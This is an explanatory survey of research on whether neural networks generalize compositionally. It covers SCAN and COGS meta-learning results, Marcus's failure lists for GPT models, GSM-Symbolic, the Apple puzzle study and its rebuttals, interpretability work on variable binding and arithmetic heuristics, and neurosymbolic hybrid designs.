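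Twenty-five people took the same test and answered 80.7% of the questions correctly, while the network averaged 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The two also made similar kinds of mistakes, but this is less impressive because the training answers for this version deliberately included human-like errors at about the human rate. The people also hadn't practiced on 100,000 languages first, as the network had, though they did have a lifetime of language and schooling.

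Lake and Baroni then applied a simpler version to the older benchmarks by repeatedly swapping the meanings of words during training. On SCAN's "jump" test, the error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% with the same basic architecture. On COGS's 18 types of new-word sentences, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network got every answer wrong on SCAN's length test and on the three types of new structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new language resembles the ones the network practiced on, but that it will not by itself let a standard network generalize beyond them.

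The network generalizes less reliably than its headline scores suggest. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) retested the most accurate version of the network, which had been trained only on correct answers. They kept the language from the human experiment but randomly generated 100 new phrases and tested each with every assignment of words to colors. The network was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25. On one of the other phrases, it was correct 16% of the time when the new word meant yellow and 62% when it meant green, though the choice of color should make no difference.

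Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the word for "three times." During training, every operation had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, though less reliably near eight, but it could not learn a word for "nine times" or even "once." When they retrained it without any operations that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn "four times" either. They did not test people on these new phrases, so the comparison with human performance is incomplete, but it is hard to imagine an adult who understands "three times" and "five times" but not "four times." Woydt and Wüst (2025) similarly argued in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that such networks can do these tasks, if at all, only in a very narrow setup.

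### Newer tests and newer models

The scores above are old, except for those from the retest and the 2025 system. More recent studies have repeated the same tests on larger models or designed harder tests.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two open language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on the old benchmarks. The models scored 81 to 84% on COGS and averaged 79 to 84% on CFQ, but scored only 12 to 23% on SCAN's length test. Rewarding them for complete correct answers worked better than training them to imitate the right answer word by word. The length scores are low partly because a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong. The model that scored 23% matched the correct pattern of actions at about 92% of positions, so it had not lost track of the command altogether, but even a low error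 rate spoils most answers when they are dozens of actions long.

The meta-learning approach also works on pictures. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created *Compositional-ARC*, a set of puzzles on small colored grids. A puzzle might show that L-shaped objects move down one cell, that green objects are mirrored, and that objects near a gray marker grow. It also shows what happens to objects that meet any two of these conditions. The task is to predict what happens to an object that meets all three. A transformer with 5.7 million weights, trained on similar puzzles, solved 78% of them. The general-purpose models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini each solved less than 3%. An 8-billion-weight model built for grid puzzles went from 0.7% to 78% after extra training on the worked examples in the test puzzles.

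Those general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, and o3-mini ran at its low reasoning setting. The scores below 3% probably don't reflect what the best current models can do, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. The study's comparison of training methods is more useful, because the small network's success shows that an ordinary transformer can solve the puzzles.

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) ask in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* whether older tests were too easy because they didn't require planning. A SCAN command names the actions and their order, so the network only has to carry them out. In their task, the network gets two 6-by-6 boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns one into the other. The moves shift rows and columns or rotate small blocks, and a later move can undo part of an earlier one. The largest of seven transformers, trained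 from scratch on 30 million examples, solved 79.6% of ordinary new boards, but only 55.3% of a set rich in interacting moves and 15.8% of the hardest third. The gap remained even when solutions were no longer than those in training. It largely disappeared when the experimenters supplied all but the last move, or chose moves that interfered less with one another. A network could therefore score well on SCAN and still have serious trouble planning. But the largest network tested had only 88 million weights, and larger networks did better throughout.

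### Combinations the model has already seen

These tests depend on knowing what the network saw in training, and with web-scale pretraining, researchers no longer know this. SCAN's files are public on GitHub. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that C4, a web collection used to train several language models, contained several benchmarks' test sets, copied from GitHub. This does not prove that SCAN was among them, but developers of the leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can seldom check. Filtering out exact copies is also not enough. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean examples from the same field.

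Even with a perfect filter, a model trained on the web has seen "jump twice," or something very like it, whatever the SCAN training set leaves out. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this combination leakage. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found signs of it by replacing words in the benchmarks with ones absent from pretraining. Accuracy dropped sharply for pretrained models but not for networks trained from scratch. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since pretrained models may also process unfamiliar strings poorly. Still, a chatbot's high score on SCAN is now weak evidence that it can combine parts in new ways.

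Inventing a new language for each test avoids much of the problem, as does training small networks from scratch, though we can learn little about large networks from small ones. Xu and colleagues withhold no examples. They show a model 16 four-letter strings, each paired with a 4-by-4 grid in which every letter controls four cells, and ask for a program that produces the grids. A program that treats each letter separately scores close to 100, and one that lists the 16 answers scores close to 0. When each letter controlled one row, o3-mini averaged 95.7 and Gemini 2.5 averaged 92.9. When the four cells were scattered at random, the averages fell to 0.7 and 10.0. The programs o3-mini wrote still reproduced almost every grid, mostly by listing them, so checking only the grids would not have revealed the difference.

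### Better training or structure supplied by hand

The early failures may have come from poor training. The "jump" result is strong evidence for this, because the same kind of transformer went from almost complete failure to almost complete success without any symbolic machinery. Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. In image recognition, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that a greater diversity of concepts produced the ability to handle new combinations, while more data of the same kind did not.

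A critic can answer that people supplied the missing structure each time. This is plainly true of a system that receives the grammar, and largely true of least-to-most prompting. It is only partly true of meta-learning, because Lake and Baroni never gave the network the rules of the test language. They did design the generator of practice languages, however, and the network's ability stopped at about the limits they had set. The objection is weakest against Orhan's pretrained networks, because nobody arranged the abundant structure that people put into human languages and computer code to help with SCAN.

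The experiments therefore count against the claim that a standard network cannot learn to combine familiar parts in new ways. They support the narrower criticism that a network tends to generalize about as far as its training data varies and can fail abruptly just beyond that. This limitation would be a serious obstacle to general AI if important problems often lie outside the training of even the largest models, but a minor one if web-scale data and further training cover nearly everything people need. The experiments use small artificial languages, so they cannot show which is the case.

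## Failure lists and altered test problems for large language models

Critics have also tested the largest models directly on everyday problems and puzzles. Some have collected questions that a model gets embarrassingly wrong. Others have made controlled changes to problems that models usually solve and measured how far the scores fall.

### The GPT-2 and GPT-3 lists

Marcus published his first list of failures in January 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2 continued whatever a user typed, so Marcus typed the beginnings of simple problems. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one cookie each. It correctly continued a prompt about someone who grew up in Athens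 with Greek as the person's language, but it gave Creole for someone who grew up in Mykonos. Its answers also changed between runs. When a prompt said that a man came from Delphi, in Greece, GPT-2 gave the language he most likely spoke as Greek, Latin or Coptic Arabic, depending on the run.

Marcus praised the model's fluency and noted that nobody had programmed it with rules about boats, animals or eclipses. But he concluded that the attempt to get intelligence from data alone had so far failed.

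GPT-3 followed a few months later with more than a hundred times as many weights. OpenAI did not give access to Marcus or his collaborator Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, so a colleague ran their tests. Marcus and Davis (2020) printed six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 has a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. GPT-3 called the juice safe when the question was multiple choice, but Marcus and Davis objected that nobody could know in advance which wording would work.

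The complete results were more balanced than the article. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests, made from about 80 prompts, most of which were run at two settings. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

### How later models did

In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) tried some of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It got five to seven of nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly one marks, and he gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the printed GPT-3 examples.

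Marcus and Davis then reran their whole set and found much less improvement. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 40 successes in 80 prompts, or 50%, compared with 45% two years earlier. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, which could reveal improvement but not deterioration. A model that gets every question right half the time by chance would get about half of its failures right on a retest, even if it hadn't changed. There was also some real deterioration, as the newer version got the problem about frogs on a log wrong after GPT-3 had answered it correctly in 2020. But the marking was strict. One answer sensibly suggested that a diner ask the waiter for a spoon, but failed because it added that a fork might do.

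GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post correctly, according to *gpt 4 solves gary marcus induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. So the best-known examples stood as failures for little more than three years. Readers objected that the prompts were by then all over the internet and probably in the training data. One reader reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well, and Alexander had also tried a similar problem alongside each of his. These checks were informal, but memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 15 prompts were only part of a set of 80, and the 50% score on the full set came from a 2022 model.

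In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus did not think the repaired examples mattered much. He agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but argued that the types of error remained, including mistakes in physical, biological and social reasoning and in keeping track of objects. He expected that he and Davis could find many such failures in GPT-4 within a day, though it might take "three paragraphs in a prompt rather than one" to cause them.

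He is right that correcting one answer does not correct the type of error. But if one new failure is enough to show that the type of error persists, almost no amount of progress could refute the claim. People also make mistakes in physical reasoning. A fairer test would choose the type of problem beforehand, generate many new examples and record how often the model fails. Failure lists cannot provide that rate because their compilers choose the examples.

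### Changing the names, the numbers and the details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) came much closer to such a test. The team, mostly at Apple, started from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school math problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with variables for the names and numbers. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions that could be solved by the same steps as the originals.

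They also made some questions longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a harder version, the price also falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a 25% discount, so the same call costs $18.

The final version adds a detail that does not affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

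The team tested 25 models. It gave each one eight worked examples before the question and required step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses that matter | One clause that does not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
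| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the best models. Most of the others did somewhat worse, perhaps because some of the original questions had leaked into their training data. But even this drop is uncertain. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the statistical test did not account for the uncertainty in the original scores, each based on only 100 questions. A model that scores 88% on 100 questions could easily score 85% or 91% on another hundred just as hard. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that under Ivanova's assumptions the drop is not statistically significant.

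The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. With it, GPT-4o scored 32 points lower than on the questions with new names and numbers. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the clause helped some of the weaker models but did not restore the scores of the others.

Some of these questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A child used to school problems, where every number usually matters, might do the same. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. When a question gave current prices, mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year and asked what to pay now, o1-preview took 10% off. The team expected that changing the names in a problem would not confuse a grade-school student who understood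 the mathematics, but did not test any students.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that these models match patterns from their training data and can't do genuine logical reasoning. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus added that nobody could build reliable agents on such a foundation. The scores support the more limited conclusion that a model scoring 77% on the distracting questions can usually ignore an irrelevant detail, but not reliably enough for work where one wrong answer in four is unacceptable. The stronger models were also much less easily distracted than the small ones, which suggests that scale or further training reduces this kind of error.

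### Making the puzzles longer

In June 2025, another Apple team tested reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) changed the length of a problem but kept its rules the same.

Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. Because the same rule works for any number of disks, the puzzle can help show whether a model applies the rule or only solves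 short cases.

The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The team compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and compared DeepSeek's R1, which uses extended reasoning, with its V3, which does not. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. The models could not run code.

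On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began writing shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or on Checker Jumping, which is probably less common on the web.

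Solution length alone does not explain these results. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues think this is probably because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the models depended on having seen similar solutions, as critics of deep learning would expect.

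In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus drew a broad conclusion from the eight-disk failures. He wrote that people often fail such puzzles because they run out of memory, which should not be a problem for a computer. The Apple team did not test people, so the study cannot show how many people could write out 255 moves without a mistake.

### Objections to the Apple study

The most widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was partly a joke. Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, reported that the rebuttal contained several mathematical errors and that Lawsen had admitted, with chagrin, that it began as a hoax. In the corrected version, Lawsen acknowledges miscalculating answer length and making a false assumption about how the models write out their moves.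 Some of the rebuttal's objections still hold up.

Lawsen is right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The Apple team had therefore marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles, and has since removed those cases. Most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, though, where the puzzle can be solved.

Another objection is that the models reached their output limit. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens (words or word fragments), so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can list about 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks. But the collapse came well before 12 disks, and the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's revised argument is that the models stopped early to save space. One had written that the pattern continued and that it would end there to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee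 and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Stopping to save space would explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move that early.

Small errors also add up over a long answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, the chance of T correct tokens in a row is pᵀ. With p = 0.999 and 2,550 tokens, the chance is about 8%, so a model might have learned the procedure and still nearly always make an error somewhere. The Apple team tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but the most probable token can also be wrong.

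The team's own figures are better evidence that a constant error rate does not fully explain the failures. A model that made a wrong move about once in 40 would complete the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle roughly once in 640 attempts, which fits the collapse at that size. But it would also fail more than half of the five-disk puzzles, and Claude solved nearly all of those. So the models apparently became less accurate per move as the puzzle grew, which a program following the rule would not do. Marcus's comparison with a FOR loop that works only for small counts fits this result well.

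The most important disagreement is over whether writing a program counts as solving the puzzle. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that solves it with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who sets an integral to be done by hand learns nothing from a student who uses software.

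A ban on code is appropriate for testing the claim that a network cannot carry out a long procedure reliably by itself, because running code would make the system a hybrid. The ban makes much less sense for testing what AI can do, since current systems have computers to run their programs. The models' ability to write the program also shows that they had the general rule in some form, even if they could not follow it through hundreds of moves.

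Lawsen also noticed a separate flaw in Blocks World. The team told the models to find the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding any solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. The models may have failed at a harder task than the one the team was scoring.

### Which failures remain in 2026

The Apple studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores do not describe the best current models. Marcus still regards the puzzle study as sound. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he points to a Tufts University study of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The best of these models completed a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi 34% of the time, and none completed a four-block version. A hybrid with a symbolic planner did far better on both.

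The model failed two times in three on even the smallest version, which does not really fit Marcus's description of the result as the Apple pattern, where models work on small puzzles and break down on larger ones. The result is also weak evidence about the largest language models, because controlling a robot is very different from writing out moves. Qi, Ye and Bian's board puzzles, also from 2026, are closer to the Apple design, but the networks in that study were small. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models now cope much better with unfamiliar problems that take many steps. In that test, however, a model can see the result of each action before choosing the next, whereas the Apple models had to write out a whole solution without feedback.

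The individual examples on the early lists of failures disappeared fastest. In 2024, changing names and numbers in school problems already had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Irrelevant details still commonly distracted the best models that year, but this was already declining. The best-supported weakness is in carrying out long procedures exactly without outside help, though the evidence for it in language models comes from 2025. Marcus wrote in 2026 that the coding agent Claude Code impressed him but still made plenty of mistakes and could not be trusted. Puzzle scores do not measure how often deployed systems make such mistakes.

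### Failing sometimes and being unable

Critics and defenders often talk past each other because a failure can mean either that a model is unreliable or that it lacks an ability. If a model solves a type of problem three times in four, it has the ability but is unreliable. More training, or a program that checks its answers, may make it useful. If it never solves a type of problem, however often it tries and however the question is worded, it may lack something only a different design can supply. Marcus's argument that general AI needs hybrids depends mainly on failures of this more serious kind, although unreliability alone would rule out what he calls robust AI.

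Most of the failures in these tests look like unreliability rather than inability. GPT-3 got the grape juice question wrong in one wording and right in another, and o1-preview ignored most of the irrelevant clauses. The collapses in the Apple puzzles come closest to inability, but a model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 11%. Even a true rate of zero would apply only to that model when given that prompt and not allowed to use code.

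A high score has a similar weakness, because a model can pass every test people have thought of and still fail the next variation. In *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, Marcus complained that outsiders could not predict which problems GPT-4 would get wrong, since OpenAI had not disclosed its training data. Examining the network itself can sometimes show whether it has learned a general rule.

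## What has been found inside trained networks

A general rule and a collection of patterns can give the same answers, so some researchers examine the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

A network may carry information it never uses, so causal intervention is a stronger method than reading those numbers. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies some internal numbers from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If a rule correctly predicts how the output changes, the copied numbers probably do the job the rule assigns to them.

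### Tracing a variable through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on programs with 16 lines that assign values to letters, followed by a query. A shortened example is b = 8, q = b, z = q, followed by a query for z. The network must trace z to q to b and answer 8. In the full programs, it must also ignore assignments outside the chain. The chains in training had up to four steps.

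For the intervention, the team also ran the network on a copy of the program with a different starting number, say b = 5. They then replaced the network's internal numbers at one position and one layer with those from the second run. Wherever this changed the answer to 5, the network was carrying the value there. In many programs, the value's location moved along the chain from layer to layer, from the 8 to the b in "q = b" and on towards the query, but in four-step programs the team could trace it only partway. They then located the parts of the internal vectors that encode numbers and variable names. Swapping only those parts changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

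Early in training, the network guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy jumped to 56% when it learned to give the number on the first line, which was often correct because long chains tended to begin there. It later learned to follow the chain, and accuracy rose above 99.9%. It could then follow chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines.

But the network never stopped using the first-line shortcut when the answer was on line 1, and its accuracy fell sharply on programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. It thus had both a general procedure and a brittle shortcut, and could use the shortcut even where the general procedure would have worked.

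### The infant patterns in a large model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, a much larger network not trained for the experiment. They used the ABA and ABB patterns from Marcus's infant experiments. The model received two examples made of random words, then the first two words of a third sequence, and had to supply the last word. It was right 95% of the time.

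The team needed to separate a word from its role in the pattern. "Cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in "cat," but that last "cat" repeats the first word (role A) in the first sequence and the middle word (role B) in the second. If copying the internal numbers at that last word makes the model complete the third sequence by the other rule, the numbers must encode the role as well as, or instead of, the word.

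Each layer of a transformer has several attention mechanisms, called heads, working side by side. The interventions picked out three groups of them:

- In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words of each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
- In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the examples to predict which role comes next.
- In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that fills this role in the unfinished sequence.

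When the team switched off the most important heads in any group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost no heads were left.

Yang and colleagues conclude that networks can reason abstractly without innate symbol-processing machinery, contrary to what Marcus argued in 2001. Their evidence for the three stages is strong, but the variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contain traces of the particular words. They also ran the interventions only on problems the model had solved, so their results don't explain why it fails one time in twenty on a task most adults would find trivial.

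### Varied data and plain networks

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether symbolic mechanisms depend on the transformer's built-in attention or on the training data. They trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns, then swapped the internal representation of role A for that of role B and counted how often the network's answer changed to the one the other rule would give.

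The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data was. It was near 0% after training on 200 different sequences and 100% after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 50 words it was 0%, and from 500 words upward it was close to 100%. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words completed new sequences correctly, but the swap flipped only 5% of their answers, so they were apparently using word statistics instead of roles. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate to 95%, and much longer training on only two eventually raised it sharply too, but ordinary test scores would not have distinguished these networks.

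A plain layered network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, so attention was unnecessary. Li and Webb also trained networks with each word appearing only as an A or only as a B, then tested them with the roles reversed. The networks failed this test with 100 words, but with 10,000 words even the plain networks passed. The test closely resembles Marcus's even-numbers experiment, in which a 1 appeared where training had always had a 0. Unlike the networks in that experiment, these start from the same vector for a word wherever it occurs. That is a design choice, but a much more modest one than a built-in mechanism for variables.

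The small transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama. They applied the rule to the new sequence differently, and it is not known how the plain network applies the rule.

### Tensor products that nobody designed

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026) reports that ordinary networks learn something close to Smolensky's tensor products by themselves. The team fitted tensor-product equations to the internal numbers of seven language models. In one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, they replaced the model's whole representation of the problem with the equations' output. On six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and predicting what Python code returns, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unaltered model's.

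The researchers could also edit the model's internal representation of a sentence. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists," they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then continued as if the economists had been the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the output changed as intended 90.3% of the time.

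The researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and a good fit doesn't prove that the model uses exactly those roles. But they left certain pairings of word and role out of the fitting, and in every task except arithmetic, five of the six, the equations still predicted those pairings much better than chance. This would be hard to explain if the model stored every pairing separately.

### Subtraction without a procedure for subtracting

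The best evidence that models can solve problems without general procedures comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), four language models had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units in each of the later layers did most of the computation. One of them is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even.

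None of these units subtracts. But if another unit favored answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get both boosts, and a few more units like these would be enough to single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics," and could assign 91% of the important units to at least one type of heuristic. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that type applied, and by less on other problems.

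The team followed the heuristics through training in one of the models, Pythia. The heuristics already accounted for Pythia's arithmetic when it first did arithmetic well, and no better method replaced them. Wu and colleagues' network, by contrast, later learned a general procedure.

Critics of deep learning suspected just this sort of patchwork, though it may be partly a product of how these models read numbers. Llama 3 treats any whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it can't easily work column by column as a child does. The researchers also defined the types of heuristic themselves, and counted a unit as a match if it fitted the pattern reasonably well. They tested older models answering in one pass, so the finding is little evidence about a model that writes out the carrying and borrowing.

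### Losing the place in a long list

A network can bind items together and still do so unreliably. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine language models with 2 to 72 billion weights retrieve one item from a list of pairs. For example, in one text Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the model is asked what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the model is asked what Ann loves. The team took the numbers the model had computed at the last word of the second text and copied them into its run on the first, just before it retrieved its answer. They could then infer from the answer what information those numbers contained.

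| What the copied numbers contain | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| The place in the list (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

All three mechanisms occurred. In lists of 20 items, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The position signal was blurred there and often led to a neighboring item, though the other two mechanisms partly compensated. With 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the items, the position information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item.

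The 20% is not an accuracy score, because the experiment deliberately sets the three mechanisms against one another. In ordinary use they agree, and the model is right much more often. Still, unlike a computer program, these models do not retrieve the tenth variable exactly as well as the first.

### What remains of the claim about binding

The general claim that neural networks cannot bind variables is no longer tenable. Small networks have learned to do it from data alone, and large ones do it without being trained specifically for it. The weaker claim, that networks don't bind variables reliably, is still fairly well supported by these studies. Networks retain shortcuts alongside general procedures, their representations of roles keep traces of the words that fill them, and an item's position in a list affects how the model finds it.

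McCoy and colleagues have a hypothesis, which they have not tested, about how this might fit with the poor results on tests like COGS. A network may build an orderly representation only for combinations that appeared in its training data. Its vectors would then look compositional, but it would still fail on a familiar word in a new position.

All of this evidence comes from networks whose weights are public, since an outsider can't run such experiments on a closed model. The tasks are also short and artificial. We therefore don't know how often the best models of 2026 fall back on heuristics in real work.

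Marcus has a good reply, which is that a network that assigns roles, applies a rule to them and looks up the values is simply implementing a symbolic system. The three stages in Llama come close to meeting his 1998 criterion for this. Yang and colleagues themselves say their results can be read as vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that symbols of some kind are needed.

Others think "implementing" is too strong. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks only approximate symbols. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the numbers GPT-OSS computes at the period. In the middle layer, it was right 71% of the time with the model's actual numbers and 96% with the tidier ones from their equation, so the symbolic structure seems to be present but noisy. An ordinary interpreter keeps a full table of variables, but Wu and colleagues' network doesn't appear to. In *Whither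 symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) propose that symbols describe the problem that minds and networks have to solve, while the processes inside only approximate them. They add that deciding when one system implements another is partly a philosophical question.

Whichever description is right, advocates of hybrid systems have to argue that the symbols inside a network are too imprecise and that an exact external program does the same job better, since they can't argue that the network has no symbols.

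## How neural and symbolic parts are combined

If the symbols inside a network are only approximate, an engineer can use an ordinary program for the work that must be exact. The many designs that do this differ mainly in whether the network calls the program or the program calls the network.

### Who calls whom

In 2020 the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrids into six types. A simplified version has five.

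| Design | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A symbolic program calls a network | A search program works through possible moves and uses a network to pick out the promising ones | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program |
| A network feeds a symbolic program | The network turns raw input, such as a picture, into symbols, and the program reasons with them | DeepProbLog |
| A network calls a symbolic program | A language model writes code, a computer runs it, and the model uses the result | A chatbot that runs Python |
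| A symbolic program trains a network | The program generates solved examples, and the network then works alone | Networks trained on integrals from algebra software |
| Rules shape the network | Logical rules become part of the network's structure or of the error it learns to reduce | Logic tensor networks, which give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1 |

Kautz's remaining type covers any network whose inputs and outputs are symbols such as words, which would make every chatbot a hybrid. If a symbolic program trains a network but plays no part in producing its answers, the system in use is pure deep learning.

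These designs can need less data than a pure neural network. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a system in which a network recognizes objects in a picture and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao told Scientific American that a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, whereas the hybrid needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

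### Training a network through a sum

Joining a network to a logic program makes training harder. Backpropagation requires calculating how a small change in the network's output would change the error, and an ordinary program that returns a single answer doesn't allow this. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by using a logic program that calculates with probabilities.

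In a well-known example, the system receives two images of handwritten digits and must give their sum. The training data labels each pair of images with the sum but doesn't identify the digits. The programmer writes one rule, that the answer is the digit in the first image plus the digit in the second, and the network has to learn to read the digits.

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, so the correct sum is 8. A half-trained network might give these probabilities:

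| | Most likely digit | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 3 (0.6) | 8 (0.3) | 5 (0.1) |
| Second image | 5 (0.7) | 6 (0.2) | 0 (0.1) |

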